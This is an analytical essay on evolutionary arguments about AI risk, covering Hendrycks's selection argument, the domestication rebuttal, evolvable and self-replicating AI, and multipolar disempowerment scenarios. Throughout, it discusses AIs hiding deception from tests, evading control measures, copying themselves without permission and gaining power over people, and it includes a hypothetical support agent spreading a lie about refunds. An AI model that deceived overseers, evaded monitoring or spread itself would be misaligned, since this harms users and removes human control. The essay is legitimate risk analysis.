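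Hendrycks's argument is most convincing for AIs that are hard to remove, because this trait needs no deception. But a system that survives doesn't necessarily spread. Banks still run decades-old programs written in the COBOL programming language because replacing them is risky, yet few firms start new projects in it. A manager who has struggled to remove one AI may insist that the next one be easy to remove. Hendrycks thinks AIs could weaken this resistance by arguing that an easy off-switch makes them less reliable, or by becoming companions that people can't bear to lose.

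The other trait Hendrycks emphasises is power. An AI with more money and better access can do more for its owner, so owners who want results have a reason to grant both. He distinguishes gaining power from hoarding. An AI that kept every resource for itself might lose to one that shared with similar AIs, just as a parent spreads its genes by making sacrifices for its children. Hendrycks counts such favouritism as selfish, and he often applies the word to AIs that are generous to one another but not to people.

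Hendrycks fears a long-run outcome he calls fitness convergence. If some AIs can rewrite their own goals, those that value their own spread above everything else will outcompete those that spend resources on other things, and beauty, pleasure and friendship would disappear as goals. An AI that valued beauty could try to grow first and pursue beauty later, but Hendrycks said in the interview that it can't be sure it will survive until then, so it would sensibly spend something now and fall behind. This reasoning works only if the contest goes on for a very long time. If a stable legal order protected property, an AI or a person could spend resources on beauty without losing everything to a rival.

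### Whether competition has already made AI less safe

Hendrycks thinks competition has been eroding safety for decades. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it followed explicit rules that its programmers could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself chess by playing against itself, which made it more versatile but harder to understand. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text and acquire abilities that their makers did not foresee. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had persuaded it to explain how to build a bomb. He notes that researchers now talk about steering AIs rather than designing them, as they used to.

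The loss of transparency is real, but this history does not show that competition caused it. Developers adopted the newer, opaque methods because they could do things that the older, transparent ones could not do at all, such as write a good essay, and a monopoly would have had the same reason to switch. Deep Blue was also safe largely because it could only play chess.

Better evidence would be cases in which a firm cut back on safety because a rival was close behind, and Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) give several in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Ford, under pressure from foreign carmakers, planned to develop its Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed out an updated airliner to compete with Airbus, and 346 people died in two crashes. In a more recent example, involving AI, a Microsoft executive wrote in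 an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later.

These cases show that competition can make products more dangerous, but they don't show how often it does, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose them from among disasters. Hendrycks's own paper also reports that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% over about 20 years, in an industry where manufacturers compete hard but a regulator has to approve each new aircraft. Safety can therefore improve quickly under competition when someone enforces a minimum standard.

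Hendrycks took a milder position in the interview than the paper suggests. He said he was not claiming there was a race to the bottom. He expected firms to settle at the lowest level of safety their market would tolerate, which is high for self-driving cars and low for chatbots, whose users accept merely reasonable answers. He acknowledged that greater ability sometimes improves safety, since a household robot with common sense is less likely to put the cat in the oven. He roughly estimated that 1% of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, concerned safety. This figure measures effort, not results, but it supports his view that the market was demanding little safety.

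### Why he does not expect kindness from AIs

Evolution also produces cooperation. Vampire bats feed hungry companions, and worker ants give up reproduction to serve their colony. Hendrycks considers the main mechanisms proposed to explain such behaviour and argues that each would either fail to protect people from AIs or make things worse.

Reciprocity explains why individuals help those who may help them in return. Hendrycks thinks reciprocity will protect people only while they have something to offer. On the podcast he compared advanced AIs dealing with people to customers waiting for the sloths who staff a government office in the film *Zootopia*. In the paper he supposes that an AI might think a million times faster than a person, so that one second for us would be 11 days for the AI. This estimate is crude because it comes from comparing the speeds of computer chips and neurons.

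An economist would object that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or carry out 20 inspections, while a person can manage one of either. The AI could write five reports in the time it takes to do one inspection. If it instead gives a person three reports in exchange for an inspection, both gain two reports. But if the AI could write more than two reports in the time it loses waiting for the person and checking the work, it will do the inspection itself. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on how much AIs lose by dealing with slow partners, and on how capable they become. It also depends on what people own, since an AI that needed land or electricity would still have to bargain with the owners if it respected their rights.

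Reputation can also support cooperation, because individuals who treat others badly find fewer partners. This would protect people if AIs regarded cheating a human as a sign that an AI would cheat other AIs too. But they might not, just as people do not assume that someone who eats beef will betray their friends.

In biology, a gene for helping relatives spreads when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the cost to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene gains if its carrier dies to save more than two of them. Hendrycks states this rule backwards, writing that the ratio of cost to benefit has to exceed relatedness. The correct rule still supports his argument, because AIs are almost unrelated to people. AIs would be much more closely related to one another, so kinship would tend to unite them against people.

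Hendrycks's own theory suggests a weak objection to his argument. He treats ideas and languages as things that evolve, and language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so AIs could count as our cultural relatives, and kin selection might favour those that help us. But for kin selection to work, helping people would have to produce more copies of the AIs that help, and an AI could probably spread its information faster by copying itself.

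Group selection favours groups whose members cooperate, but Hendrycks argues that it would favour mixed groups of humans and AIs only if the humans contributed something. Otherwise, groups made up only of AIs would beat the mixed ones. Teams of humans and chess programs once played better than programs alone, but no longer do. He also notes that cooperation within a group often goes with hostility to outsiders, as among chimpanzees. His argument is strong if people become useless to AIs, but weak until then.

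Cleverer AIs might also discover through moral reasoning that harming people is wrong. Hendrycks answers that relying on this means assuming that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people, and that AIs will act on them. A utilitarian AI, for example, might conclude that it could create more happiness by replacing people with digital minds. These are good reasons not to rely entirely on moral progress, but they don't show that AIs will be selfish. Developers can also train an AI to behave decently without first settling whether moral truths exist.

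### His remedies and the AI Leviathan

Hendrycks does not think any single remedy will work, so he proposes several that might make up for one another's weaknesses. He would start by giving AIs better motives. Simple goals encourage cheating, as when an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to circle the same three targets for points and never finished the race. He suggests that an AI could simulate a parliament of moral theories, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how plausible people find it. If utilitarians had 40% of the seats and two other schools had 30% each, no theory could win a vote without making a deal.

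Hendrycks proposes internal constraints, such as an artificial conscience that screens an AI's planned actions and blocks harmful ones even when nobody is watching. Developers could also inspect an AI's workings for hidden plans. He acknowledges that selection may favour AIs that evade these checks. Volkswagen programmed its cars to emit less during official tests, and an AI might behave well only when tested. An AI could even pass a perfect lie detector if it believed that a dangerous plan was safe.

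Hendrycks argues that even if every AI had good motives, a good outcome would not be guaranteed. One reason is what he calls goal subordination. When an AI delegates parts of a goal to other AIs, they may pursue their own goals instead, as departments in a large company often do. Individually sensible choices can also produce an outcome nobody wants. He imagines military leaders who think that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that refusing guarantees defeat. They might well accept the risk, and so might their enemies.

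For this reason Hendrycks proposes an institution called an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state that keeps the peace by holding a monopoly on force. Cooperative AIs, with help from people, would band together to stop any AI that tried to dominate the others. He takes the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that human groups stay relatively equal because their members combine against would-be tyrants. Hanson also expects AIs to restrain lawless AIs, but he relies on competitors, advisers and existing law. Hendrycks wants people to build the technical means for AIs to cooperate openly before it is needed.

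A Leviathan would bring back some of the concentrated power that the economists doubted. Hendrycks accepts that it would be useless if one AI became stronger than all the rest combined, but it could fail well before that. Suppose the strongest of ten AIs has 35% of their total power and the second strongest has 20%. The other nine can still overrule the strongest, but the top two together outweigh the other eight and could run the Leviathan for their own benefit.

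Hanson doubts that a single project will take over, because he thinks none is likely to outgrow all its rivals. His argument doesn't rule out a takeover by a coalition such as the Leviathan, which would get its strength by agreement. If it could defeat any selfish AI, it could probably defeat people too. Hendrycks writes that cooperation among AIs would be catastrophic if they used it against humans, so he would include people in the Leviathan and design AIs that need human wellbeing to work properly. But he expects selection to act against this arrangement, since AIs that don't have to support people would be more efficient. Dividing power among several Leviathans would make it harder for one to oppress everyone, but selection would begin again as they competed with one another.

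Hendrycks also wants governments to approve advanced AIs much as they approve aircraft, and to negotiate treaties that limit military uses. At the end of the paper, he urges companies and countries to cooperate so closely that they "extinguish competitive pressures". Competition law generally forbids firms from agreeing not to compete, so governments would have to permit such an agreement or impose one.

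### From evolution to deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues included the argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a broader survey for general readers. They sorted the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, accidents in organisations and rogue AIs. They discussed natural selection under the AI race, as a long-run result of continued racing between companies and countries. They thought failure to stop such races was the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. Their remedies included public control of general-purpose AI, which would also concentrate power in governments.

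In April 2023, Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) gave Hendrycks's probability of doom as above 80%. Cowen could not see why Hendrycks found his own paper so compelling, and asked for a formal model. In the June interview Hendrycks said "let's say I'm at 80%" and divided the risk loosely among several causes. Competitive pressure was the largest, and misuse and accidents accounted for some of the rest. He gave only about 10% to an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to rebel. He did not calculate any of these figures, so they reflect how worried he was but add no evidence. The division helps explain why he wrote the paper. He wanted to know whether people would be safe if researchers learned to detect every scheming AI, and he concluded that they would not.

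Hendrycks's best-known later proposal makes rivalry between states useful as a deterrent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed about to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, for example by hacking its training runs or, in the extreme, attacking its data centres. Because states would expect this, none would try to gain such a lead. The paper also recommends keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and strengthening each country's own AI industry.

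This resembles the AI Leviathan, with states in place of AIs, because weaker parties act against whichever one tries to dominate. It also brings Hendrycks closer to the economists, since it relies on rivals to police each other. But sabotage can deter only a project that rivals can see and consider an urgent threat. It could prevent a takeover by one state, the danger Hendrycks gave less weight to in 2023, but not the gradual spread of AIs that are hard to switch off, because no government is likely to attack a data centre over another country's payroll software. A state that followed the advice to strengthen its AI industry might even speed up that spread.

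## Breeding or wild evolution: what biology suggests

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think the wild animals in Hendrycks's argument are poor models for AI. Their paper *The Selfish Machine?*, in *Philosophical Studies*, compares AIs with dogs and crops instead. Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher replied in April 2026 that people who breed for intelligence may lose control of what they breed. The debate continued that summer in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) and on Boudry's blog.

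### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich start from an idea in Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, and a population that meets them can be more or less Darwinian in other ways. In the textbook case, individuals copy themselves accurately but not perfectly, change comes in small steps, and success depends on an individual's own traits rather than on luck. Other cases lack some of these features. Empires grow at one another's expense without having offspring, and most computer viruses make copies that never mutate.

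AI development differs from textbook natural selection in several ways. Engineers can replace a whole design instead of adjusting it slightly. Useful features can also pass between unrelated systems. A zebra inherits only from its parents, but an AI company can borrow a competitor's method or build on a model that someone else has released. Above all, engineers have some foresight. AI developers can predict some of the effects of a change, much as an aircraft designer who understands aerodynamics can rule out most wing shapes without building them. Boudry and Friederich think foresight matters most when people decide which variants to keep. Even if the variants arose at random, the people choosing among them would determine what the population became good at.

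Large changes and borrowing make AI development less like animal evolution, but not obviously safer. Bacteria also borrow genes from quite different bacteria, which is a large part of why antibiotic resistance spreads so fast. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the biologists in this dispute think an AI could similarly predict which abilities it needs to survive, find code that provides them, and add it to itself. Borrowing makes it harder for a separate family of AIs that favours its own kind to evolve, but it also lets AIs acquire a trick for evading oversight from an unrelated AI.

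The argument from foresight has a gap too. Boudry and Friederich write that if AIs came to design their own successors, evolution would not be blind, because the AIs would plan it. They doubt that a superintelligence would submit to a process as clumsy as natural selection. They may be right, but a breeder's foresight serves the breeder. Farmers have benefited from breeding chickens, for example, but the chickens may not have. In the model by Harris (2026), AIs design their own successors, yet deception can still spread. Foresight makes people safer only if it is their own or belongs to someone who cares about them.

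### Dogs, aircraft and reactors

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that current AIs are thoroughly domesticated. GPT-5 exists because people decided to build, test and release it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild with other language models.

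Many breeds of dog are gentle and obedient because people killed the aggressive ones or refused to breed from them. This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions, and the competition was severe, yet it produced the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich therefore argue that when Hendrycks predicts selfish AIs, he switches from the minimal definition of natural selection to a narrower one in which nobody is choosing.

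Dogs are a sound counterexample to the claim that strong selection always produces selfishness. They are weaker evidence that AIs will be gentle because, as Boudry and Friederich themselves say, the outcome depends on what the breeders want. People have also bred dogs to fight, and the American Bully XL is sometimes a danger to its own owner. An army that selected AIs to kill efficiently would have domesticated them in the technical sense.

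Dog breeders also suffered from their animals' bad traits in a way that AI developers may not. A shepherd lived with his dogs, and a vicious one might bite his own children. If an AI's bad behaviour falls mainly on strangers, neither its maker nor its user has the shepherd's reason to get rid of it. The comparison with dogs therefore can't support the economists' belief that owners and customers will discipline AIs, because it assumes that the people doing the selecting suffer from the bad traits.

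Boudry and Friederich use aircraft and nuclear reactors as examples of technologies that became safer while companies and countries competed over them. Airlines compete partly on safety, and a serious lapse can ruin one. The bombing of a Pan Am jet over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that led to expensive settlements and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated, even counting its accidents, although early critics predicted that the rush to build cheap reactors would wear down safety standards.

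The nuclear example shows more about regulation than about competition, since many reactor operators were state-owned or regulated monopolies. Boudry and Friederich also mention analysts who think the rules became excessive and held back the industry's growth. An AI industry that became safe in the same way might have to grow more slowly than its investors expect.

They accept that AI differs from both technologies. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, and work through each in advance. A general-purpose AI could help someone make a biological weapon, concentrate political power or seize computers for itself, and nobody can be sure of having listed every danger. Engineers also understand reactors much better than the inside of a large AI model. Boudry and Friederich reply that neither difference is a reason to expect selfishness in particular. This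 is a fair but narrow answer to Hendrycks, because an AI can be dangerous without being selfish.

### Evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry make a distinction similar to the one between domesticated and feral animals. In their breeder scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In their ecosystem scenarios, selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. They warn that AI research is moving from the first kind of scenario towards the second. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist who wrote a standard work on the major transitions in evolution with John Maynard Smith.

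One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental program that improves AI agents for writing software. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests whether the new version works. The agents get better at modifying agents as well as at other programming. In the essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that this is still breeding, because the agents reproduce according to their scores on two sets of programming problems that people chose.

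Boudry is right that people set the goal, but they are less involved than a dog breeder, because no one inspects each agent before it reproduces. A farmer who let a machine choose next year's seed by weighing the grain would still control the criterion, but he might not notice that the heaviest plants had also become poisonous. Experiments with simple self-copying programs show that cheats and parasites emerge once nobody controls copying, and both sides accept this.

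Müller and colleagues also expect AI evolution to be fast, partly because AIs can inherit what earlier ones learned. This matters because Boudry is reassured by how long dangerous traits would take to evolve. He writes in one essay that a drive for self-preservation would need thousands of generations of blind selection, and in a later one that it would take millions of rounds. At one generation a day, a thousand generations take less than three years, whereas a million take about 2,700. A trait that already exists can spread much sooner. If one copy in a million leaves 1.2 times as many copies per generation as the rest, and its descendants do the same, they will make up half of the population after about 76 generations. That is around 150 years for an animal that breeds every two years and 11 weeks for a program that copies itself daily. The inheritance of acquired traits therefore weakens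 Boudry's argument from time, but it isn't evidence about whether the traits that spread will be bad.

The biologists use parasites to argue that an AI could be dangerous long before it was cleverer than people. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no brain but manipulates mammals that do. *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper on the ethics of breeding robots, similarly argues that robots with only animal-level intelligence could do serious harm, especially if they cooperated as ants and wasps do.

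Rabies shows that manipulation doesn't require intelligence. But the virus evolved this ability by infecting mammals over a very long time, and a newly escaped program would have no such history. Rabies also hardly ever passes from one person to another, so it kills individuals without threatening humanity. The comparison is a reason to watch simple self-copying programs, but not to expect one to take over.

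### Antibiotics and imperfect control

Müller and colleagues' most useful analogy is with antibiotic resistance. When a drug kills most of the bacteria in a patient, the survivors include those that can resist it, and their descendants inherit the resistance. The biologists argue that any control on the reproduction of evolving AIs that is not completely effective will likewise favour the AIs best at escaping it.

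Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI are spreading without permission and ten of them are good at hiding. Investigators remove 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the ones that hide well. About 15 copies are left, and 5 of those are good at hiding, up from 1% of the population to a third. If the survivors triple in number before each new search, the copies that hide well will increase by half every round. Soon they will make up almost the whole population, which will keep growing even though the first search removed nearly every copy.

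The result reverses if the survivors multiply more slowly. If they increase by only half between searches, the number of hidden copies falls by a quarter every round, and they eventually die out even though each search misses half of them. Control doesn't have to be perfect as long as it removes copies faster than they replace themselves. Health workers, for example, eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone. They vaccinated people around each outbreak, and the virus never evolved a way around the vaccine.

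Müller and colleagues are therefore right that imperfect control selects for evasion. Their claim that only perfect control is safe goes too far, because safety also depends on how quickly the copies multiply and whether they can find a way to evade control. AIs may still be harder to eradicate than smallpox, which infected only humans and produced visible symptoms.

### Breeding for intelligence

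Müller and colleagues' main objection to the dog analogy is that people have bred animals for traits that don't affect whether people can control them. A cow bred to give more milk is no better at opening gates. But developers select AIs for intelligence, the trait people rely on to stay in charge. According to NeuroLogica Blog (2026), nobody has ever bred an animal more intelligent than humans. Domestication therefore offers no precedent for AI developers' attempts to exceed human intelligence.

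Boudry replies that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to escape. Chess computers have improved for decades and now beat every grandmaster without having become harder to control, so one kind of ability can grow enormously without any such wish. But a chess program doesn't know that it is a program or that somebody could switch it off. In their joint paper, Boudry and Friederich expect developers to build AIs that understand their own situation, because such AIs will be much more powerful. If an AI understands why its makers test it, it poses a problem that chess programs didn't.

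The biologists returned to this problem in July 2026, when PNAS published their reply alongside *Domesticated, not feral*, a commentary in which Boudry condensed his essay. They argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge complex AIs by their phenotype, meaning observable traits as opposed to genes. Müller and colleagues think this makes rare, catastrophic failures hard to find in advance.

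Suppose an AI fails disastrously in one task out of 100,000. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks will see no such failure about nine times in ten. If customers then use it for a million tasks a day, it will fail this way about ten times a day. Testing could miss the failure even if the AI did not know it was being tested.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that people probably won't understand what happens inside advanced AIs, but points out that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Breeders did make mistakes, though. American breeders released the Lenape potato in 1967 because it made excellent crisps, and withdrew it within a few years after finding that it contained too much of a natural toxin. They could fix the mistake because a potato doesn't spread by itself and the damage was small. Breeding by outward traits is safe enough when mistakes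 are small and reversible, but the biologists are worried about large, irreversible ones.

However, developers can see a little more than the old breeders could. Boudry and Friederich's paper mentions research that identifies meaningful features inside language models, some of which Hendrycks co-wrote. If this research succeeds, people will be able to select AIs partly by what goes on inside them, as modern plant breeders select by genes. Müller and colleagues say that evaluation will "inevitably" be phenotypic, but this is a prediction about research still under way.

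### Whose interest deception serves

An AI that understood how people chose among AIs could hide the traits they wanted to remove. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI would do this, but they think the argument is nearly circular, since an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. They add that a truly Darwinian version of the argument would need each generation to become slightly more selfish without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no good reason to expect that.

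Natural selection explains how a trait spreads but doesn't explain where it first comes from, so the charge of circularity is mistaken. The first bacterium to resist a drug usually got its resistance from a random mutation, and selection then made it common. Similarly, a slightly selfish AI might first appear by accident in training and then spread because it hid its selfishness well. Whether this happens depends on how often such AIs arise and how good designers are at finding them.

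Boudry later argues that a language model's false statements don't serve an interest the way deception in nature can. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't know that it is deceiving birds, but the deception serves an interest because the genes for false eyes become more common when birds leave the moth alone. A language model's future spread, he writes, doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He thinks models produce deceptive text because they learned from human writing, in which people often deceive one another, and that a model playing a rogue AI is no more scheming than a model writing a love letter is in love.

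Boudry finds support in an essay on AI and evolution by Eric Drexler, the engineer who expected advanced AI to consist of many separate services. Drexler argues that when people develop AI, selection acts on parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), designs and training methods, not on whole AIs that must compete to survive. He also notes that developers increasingly build systems out of dozens of models that start up when needed, do a small job and shut down, so there is no lasting individual that could have interests.

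Drexler's argument is a good reason to doubt that today's AIs want to survive as animals do, but it doesn't rule out selfish traits in the behavioural sense. Animals' bodies are temporary too, and Boudry and Friederich explain that biologists attribute "selfishness" to genes because genes outlast bodies. The lasting parts of an AI system include its parameters, its instructions and any notes it saves. These can spread even if every running copy disappears within a minute.

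A customer-service agent might save a note that customers leave sooner when told their refund is on its way. Many of these refunds don't exist. A manager sees that the agent finishes conversations quickly and copies its notes to 200 other agents. The lie spreads because it shortens conversations, although no agent had any interest in spreading it. It will stop spreading if customers complain and the manager deletes the note, but not if customers give up.

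Boudry would probably call this domesticated evolution and attribute the harm to the manager's greed or carelessness. He says the same about companies that select AIs for keeping users hooked, and compares them with tobacco companies that designed cigarettes to be addictive. But a manager can copy those notes without wanting agents that lie. Boudry and Friederich mention that Darwin placed "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed without planning to, between deliberate breeding and natural selection. Much of AI selection may belong there.

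Müller and colleagues don't assume that an AI has interests of its own either. They argue that deception, wherever it comes from, gives AIs leverage over people, which could help the AIs gain other abilities, including copying themselves. Boudry answers that developers retrain AIs that seem deceptive, so deceiving people makes an AI less likely to spread. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who observes that newer models do better on tests of how well they follow human wishes. This is encouraging, but these tests again measure outward behaviour, so an AI that hid its deception well enough would also score highly.

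### What the two sides agree on

Boudry, Friederich and their critics all think that AIs that copied themselves, varied and competed for resources without human supervision would be a grave danger. They agree that Lewontin's conditions alone don't show that AIs will become selfish, and that it matters a great deal who controls their reproduction. They also think the debate about AI risk pays too little attention to evolution and too much to the moment when AI matches human intelligence. Müller and colleagues don't go as far as Hendrycks, who thinks market competition already amounts to the dangerous kind of evolution. An earlier essay, *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022), argues that computers can't evolve to replace humans unless they learn to replicate without human help and keep getting better at it.

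Boudry even supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AIs, and he thinks it plausible that somebody will release one anyway, by accident or on purpose. The disagreement is over how soon this could happen and how bad it would be. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AIs copied themselves without authorisation, though they say this ability did not come from evolution.

They also object that Boudry assumes central control over copying, although anyone can copy and change an AI once its makers publish its parameters. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders produced the dogs and crops people have today. He thinks many breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one selfish type.

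Variety makes convergence less likely, but it increases the chance that someone breeds or releases something dangerous. If each of 1,000 independent groups has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 63%. Unlike a vicious dog, which can attack only the people it meets, an escaped program could copy itself to computers around the world.

### What feral AIs might do

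Boudry expects an escape to lead to an arms race between feral AIs and defenders, including well-behaved AIs. He argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, predators rarely eat all their prey, and viruses often become milder. He also treats computer viruses as a natural experiment, because they have spread since the 1980s without bringing down civilisation.

Most parasites spare their hosts because they need them to survive. An escaped AI would depend on people at first, because people run the power stations and repair the computers, but it would depend on them less once machines could do this work. Parasites with other hosts can be much deadlier. A skin fungus that infects many kinds of amphibian has probably driven dozens of species to extinction in the past half-century, since it doesn't need any one of them. Boudry acknowledges that human hunters wiped out many large animals,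 but argues that feral AIs would have to compete with tame ones. Like Hanson's, his argument therefore relies on tame AIs being about as capable as feral ones and staying on our side.

Computer viruses are also a poor test because, as Boudry and Friederich note, most of them copy without variation. They improve mostly because criminals rewrite them. Software that changes at random usually stops working. Drexler made a similar point about machines, according to Futurismic's *Intelligent design*, arguing that evolving things must be able to survive small, uncoordinated changes, as living things can and many machines can't. Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* qualified this by arguing that evolution changes the instructions rather than the machine, so machines could evolve if small changes to their instructions often produced other workable designs. A program that used a language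 model to rewrite itself would make fewer useless changes than random mutation would. Computer viruses have been harmless to civilisation partly because they can't rewrite themselves in this way, but a future AI might be able to.

A reader of Boudry's essay offered a more hopeful comparison with feral dogs, which don't turn back into wolves. Some are aggressive, but they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because their ancestors long lived under human control. An escaped AI would also start with the habits its makers gave it. How long those habits lasted would depend on whether they got in the way of copying and how fast the AI reproduced, so the comparison gives reason to expect some delay but not lasting protection.

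Müller and colleagues fear that evolving AI could become a new major transition in evolution, like the joining of single cells into animals and plants, and that it might dominate or replace humans. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in PNAS in 2025 that people and AIs might instead merge into a new kind of individual. In a summary by the German science news service idw, Rainey notes that in many such transitions the participants lost their autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of life. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, were once free-living bacteria and can no longer survive alone. Most people might refuse a merger on those terms, even if it counted as a success in biology.

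### Precaution and complete control

The biologists recommend that AI reproduction remain under central human control, which must be "absolute and complete" according to their institute's announcement. This rule would probably end the free release of powerful models, since no one can control the copying of a file that thousands of people have downloaded. It would also weaken the economists' safeguard, which relies on many independent firms and customers choosing among AIs, because one authority would decide which AIs could spread.

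Müller and colleagues defend strong measures with the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992 to protect the environment. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because experts disagree about how dangerous AI is and some fear that society will collapse, the biologists conclude that governments should act on the worst outcome experts consider possible.

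Boudry objects that the principle covers the risks of using a technology but not the risks of doing without it. By his account, opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from burning fossil fuels. Denmark and Britain restricted AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine because of rare blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots. He concedes that a stricter rule may make sense for irreversible catastrophes.

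The wording of the Rio Declaration is closer to Boudry's position than its defenders suggest. It calls for "cost-effective" measures, so someone must estimate what a measure costs and how much danger it removes. A ban on releasing programs designed to copy themselves onto other people's computers would pass that test easily, since it would cost honest users almost nothing. Complete control over the copying of every AI would cost far more, and Müller and colleagues have estimated neither its costs nor its benefits. They also find it alarming that they and Hendrycks reached similar intuitions, but they had read his paper and used it in their own, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent warnings would be.

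Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, propose a way to tell when strict control is necessary. They would check whether an AI system can copy itself, whether changes to it persist, how it varies, what determines which versions survive, and how much access it has to the outside world. Under their proposal, developers of powerful agents would have to keep records of ancestry, as dog breeders do, and could not let an agent obtain its own computing power or deploy itself. Someone would also have to test in advance that the agent can be shut down.

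A company's support agent might rewrite its own instructions while managers keep the versions customers like best. This agent would meet most of these conditions, but it would still belong to the biologists' breeder scenario because it could not copy itself. If the company then let the agent rent servers and start new copies whenever demand rose, it would remove the main barrier to the ecosystem scenario, perhaps intending only to shorten customers' waiting times.

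## Selection among firms and states that use AI

People could lose their influence over the world even if no AI copied itself without permission and every AI did exactly what its owner asked, because selection would still act on the owners. Firms and states that hand more of their work to AI may outgrow those that hand over less, and their way of treating people would spread with them. Unlike Hendrycks's warning, this one doesn't require the AIs to be selfish.

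Suppose two courier companies use the same AI to plan their work, and each charges $100 for a delivery contract. Each contract costs them $97, including $2 for staff who check the AI's decisions and overrule the dangerous or unfair ones. If one company dismisses its checkers, its costs fall to $95. It can cut its price to $96 and still make $1 on each contract, while its rival loses $1 at that price. The rival has to dismiss its checkers or close. The AI has followed its instructions throughout and customers are paying less, but nobody is checking its decisions any more.

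### Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a story of this kind in March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Technology companies sell software that first helps managers and then replaces them, and firms that are slow to automate fall behind. Highly automated firms in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another. Within a few years their network, which Critch calls the production web, needs nothing from outside. It sells people so many cheap goods that nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people agree that the web is harming them, they can't stop it, and it gradually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

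Critch then retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. In a faster version, automated organisations win over the public by giving away houses. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue whichever participants carry it out. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, so it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. Critch therefore doubts that aligning or shutting down a single AI or company would be enough, and he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

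Critch's four stories don't show that their shared ending is likely, because he wrote the same competitive pressure into all of them. The stories also rely on misaligned AI. Each firm appears to be maximising production, but its real objectives lie in "large and opaque networks of parameters" that developers tuned when the software was new. If those objectives matched the shareholders' wishes, an automated firm could trade in the web as efficiently as any other and still pay its profits to people, who would presumably spend some of the money on keeping the air breathable. To reach the same ending without misaligned AI, Critch would need some other reason why the owners' wishes no longer affect what firms do.

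### Why institutions have served people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why people's wishes might stop counting. They cite a later version of the production web, by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but they begin by asking why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do, a question Critch's stories left open.

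Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and partly because institutions depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even a dictator needs workers who can read and police officers who will turn up. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence does more for people than elections do, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

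In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People earn most of their money by being useful to someone and then spend it on what they want. If AI does the work, people lose their wages, and businesses lose their reason to cater to them.

Competition speeds up the replacement of workers by AI. A company can copy an AI in minutes, run it all night, and pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. Workers who expect a machine to take over an occupation stop training for it, which makes them even easier to replace. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, falling wages would be a late warning, because workers would be doing well until shortly before they lost their bargaining power.

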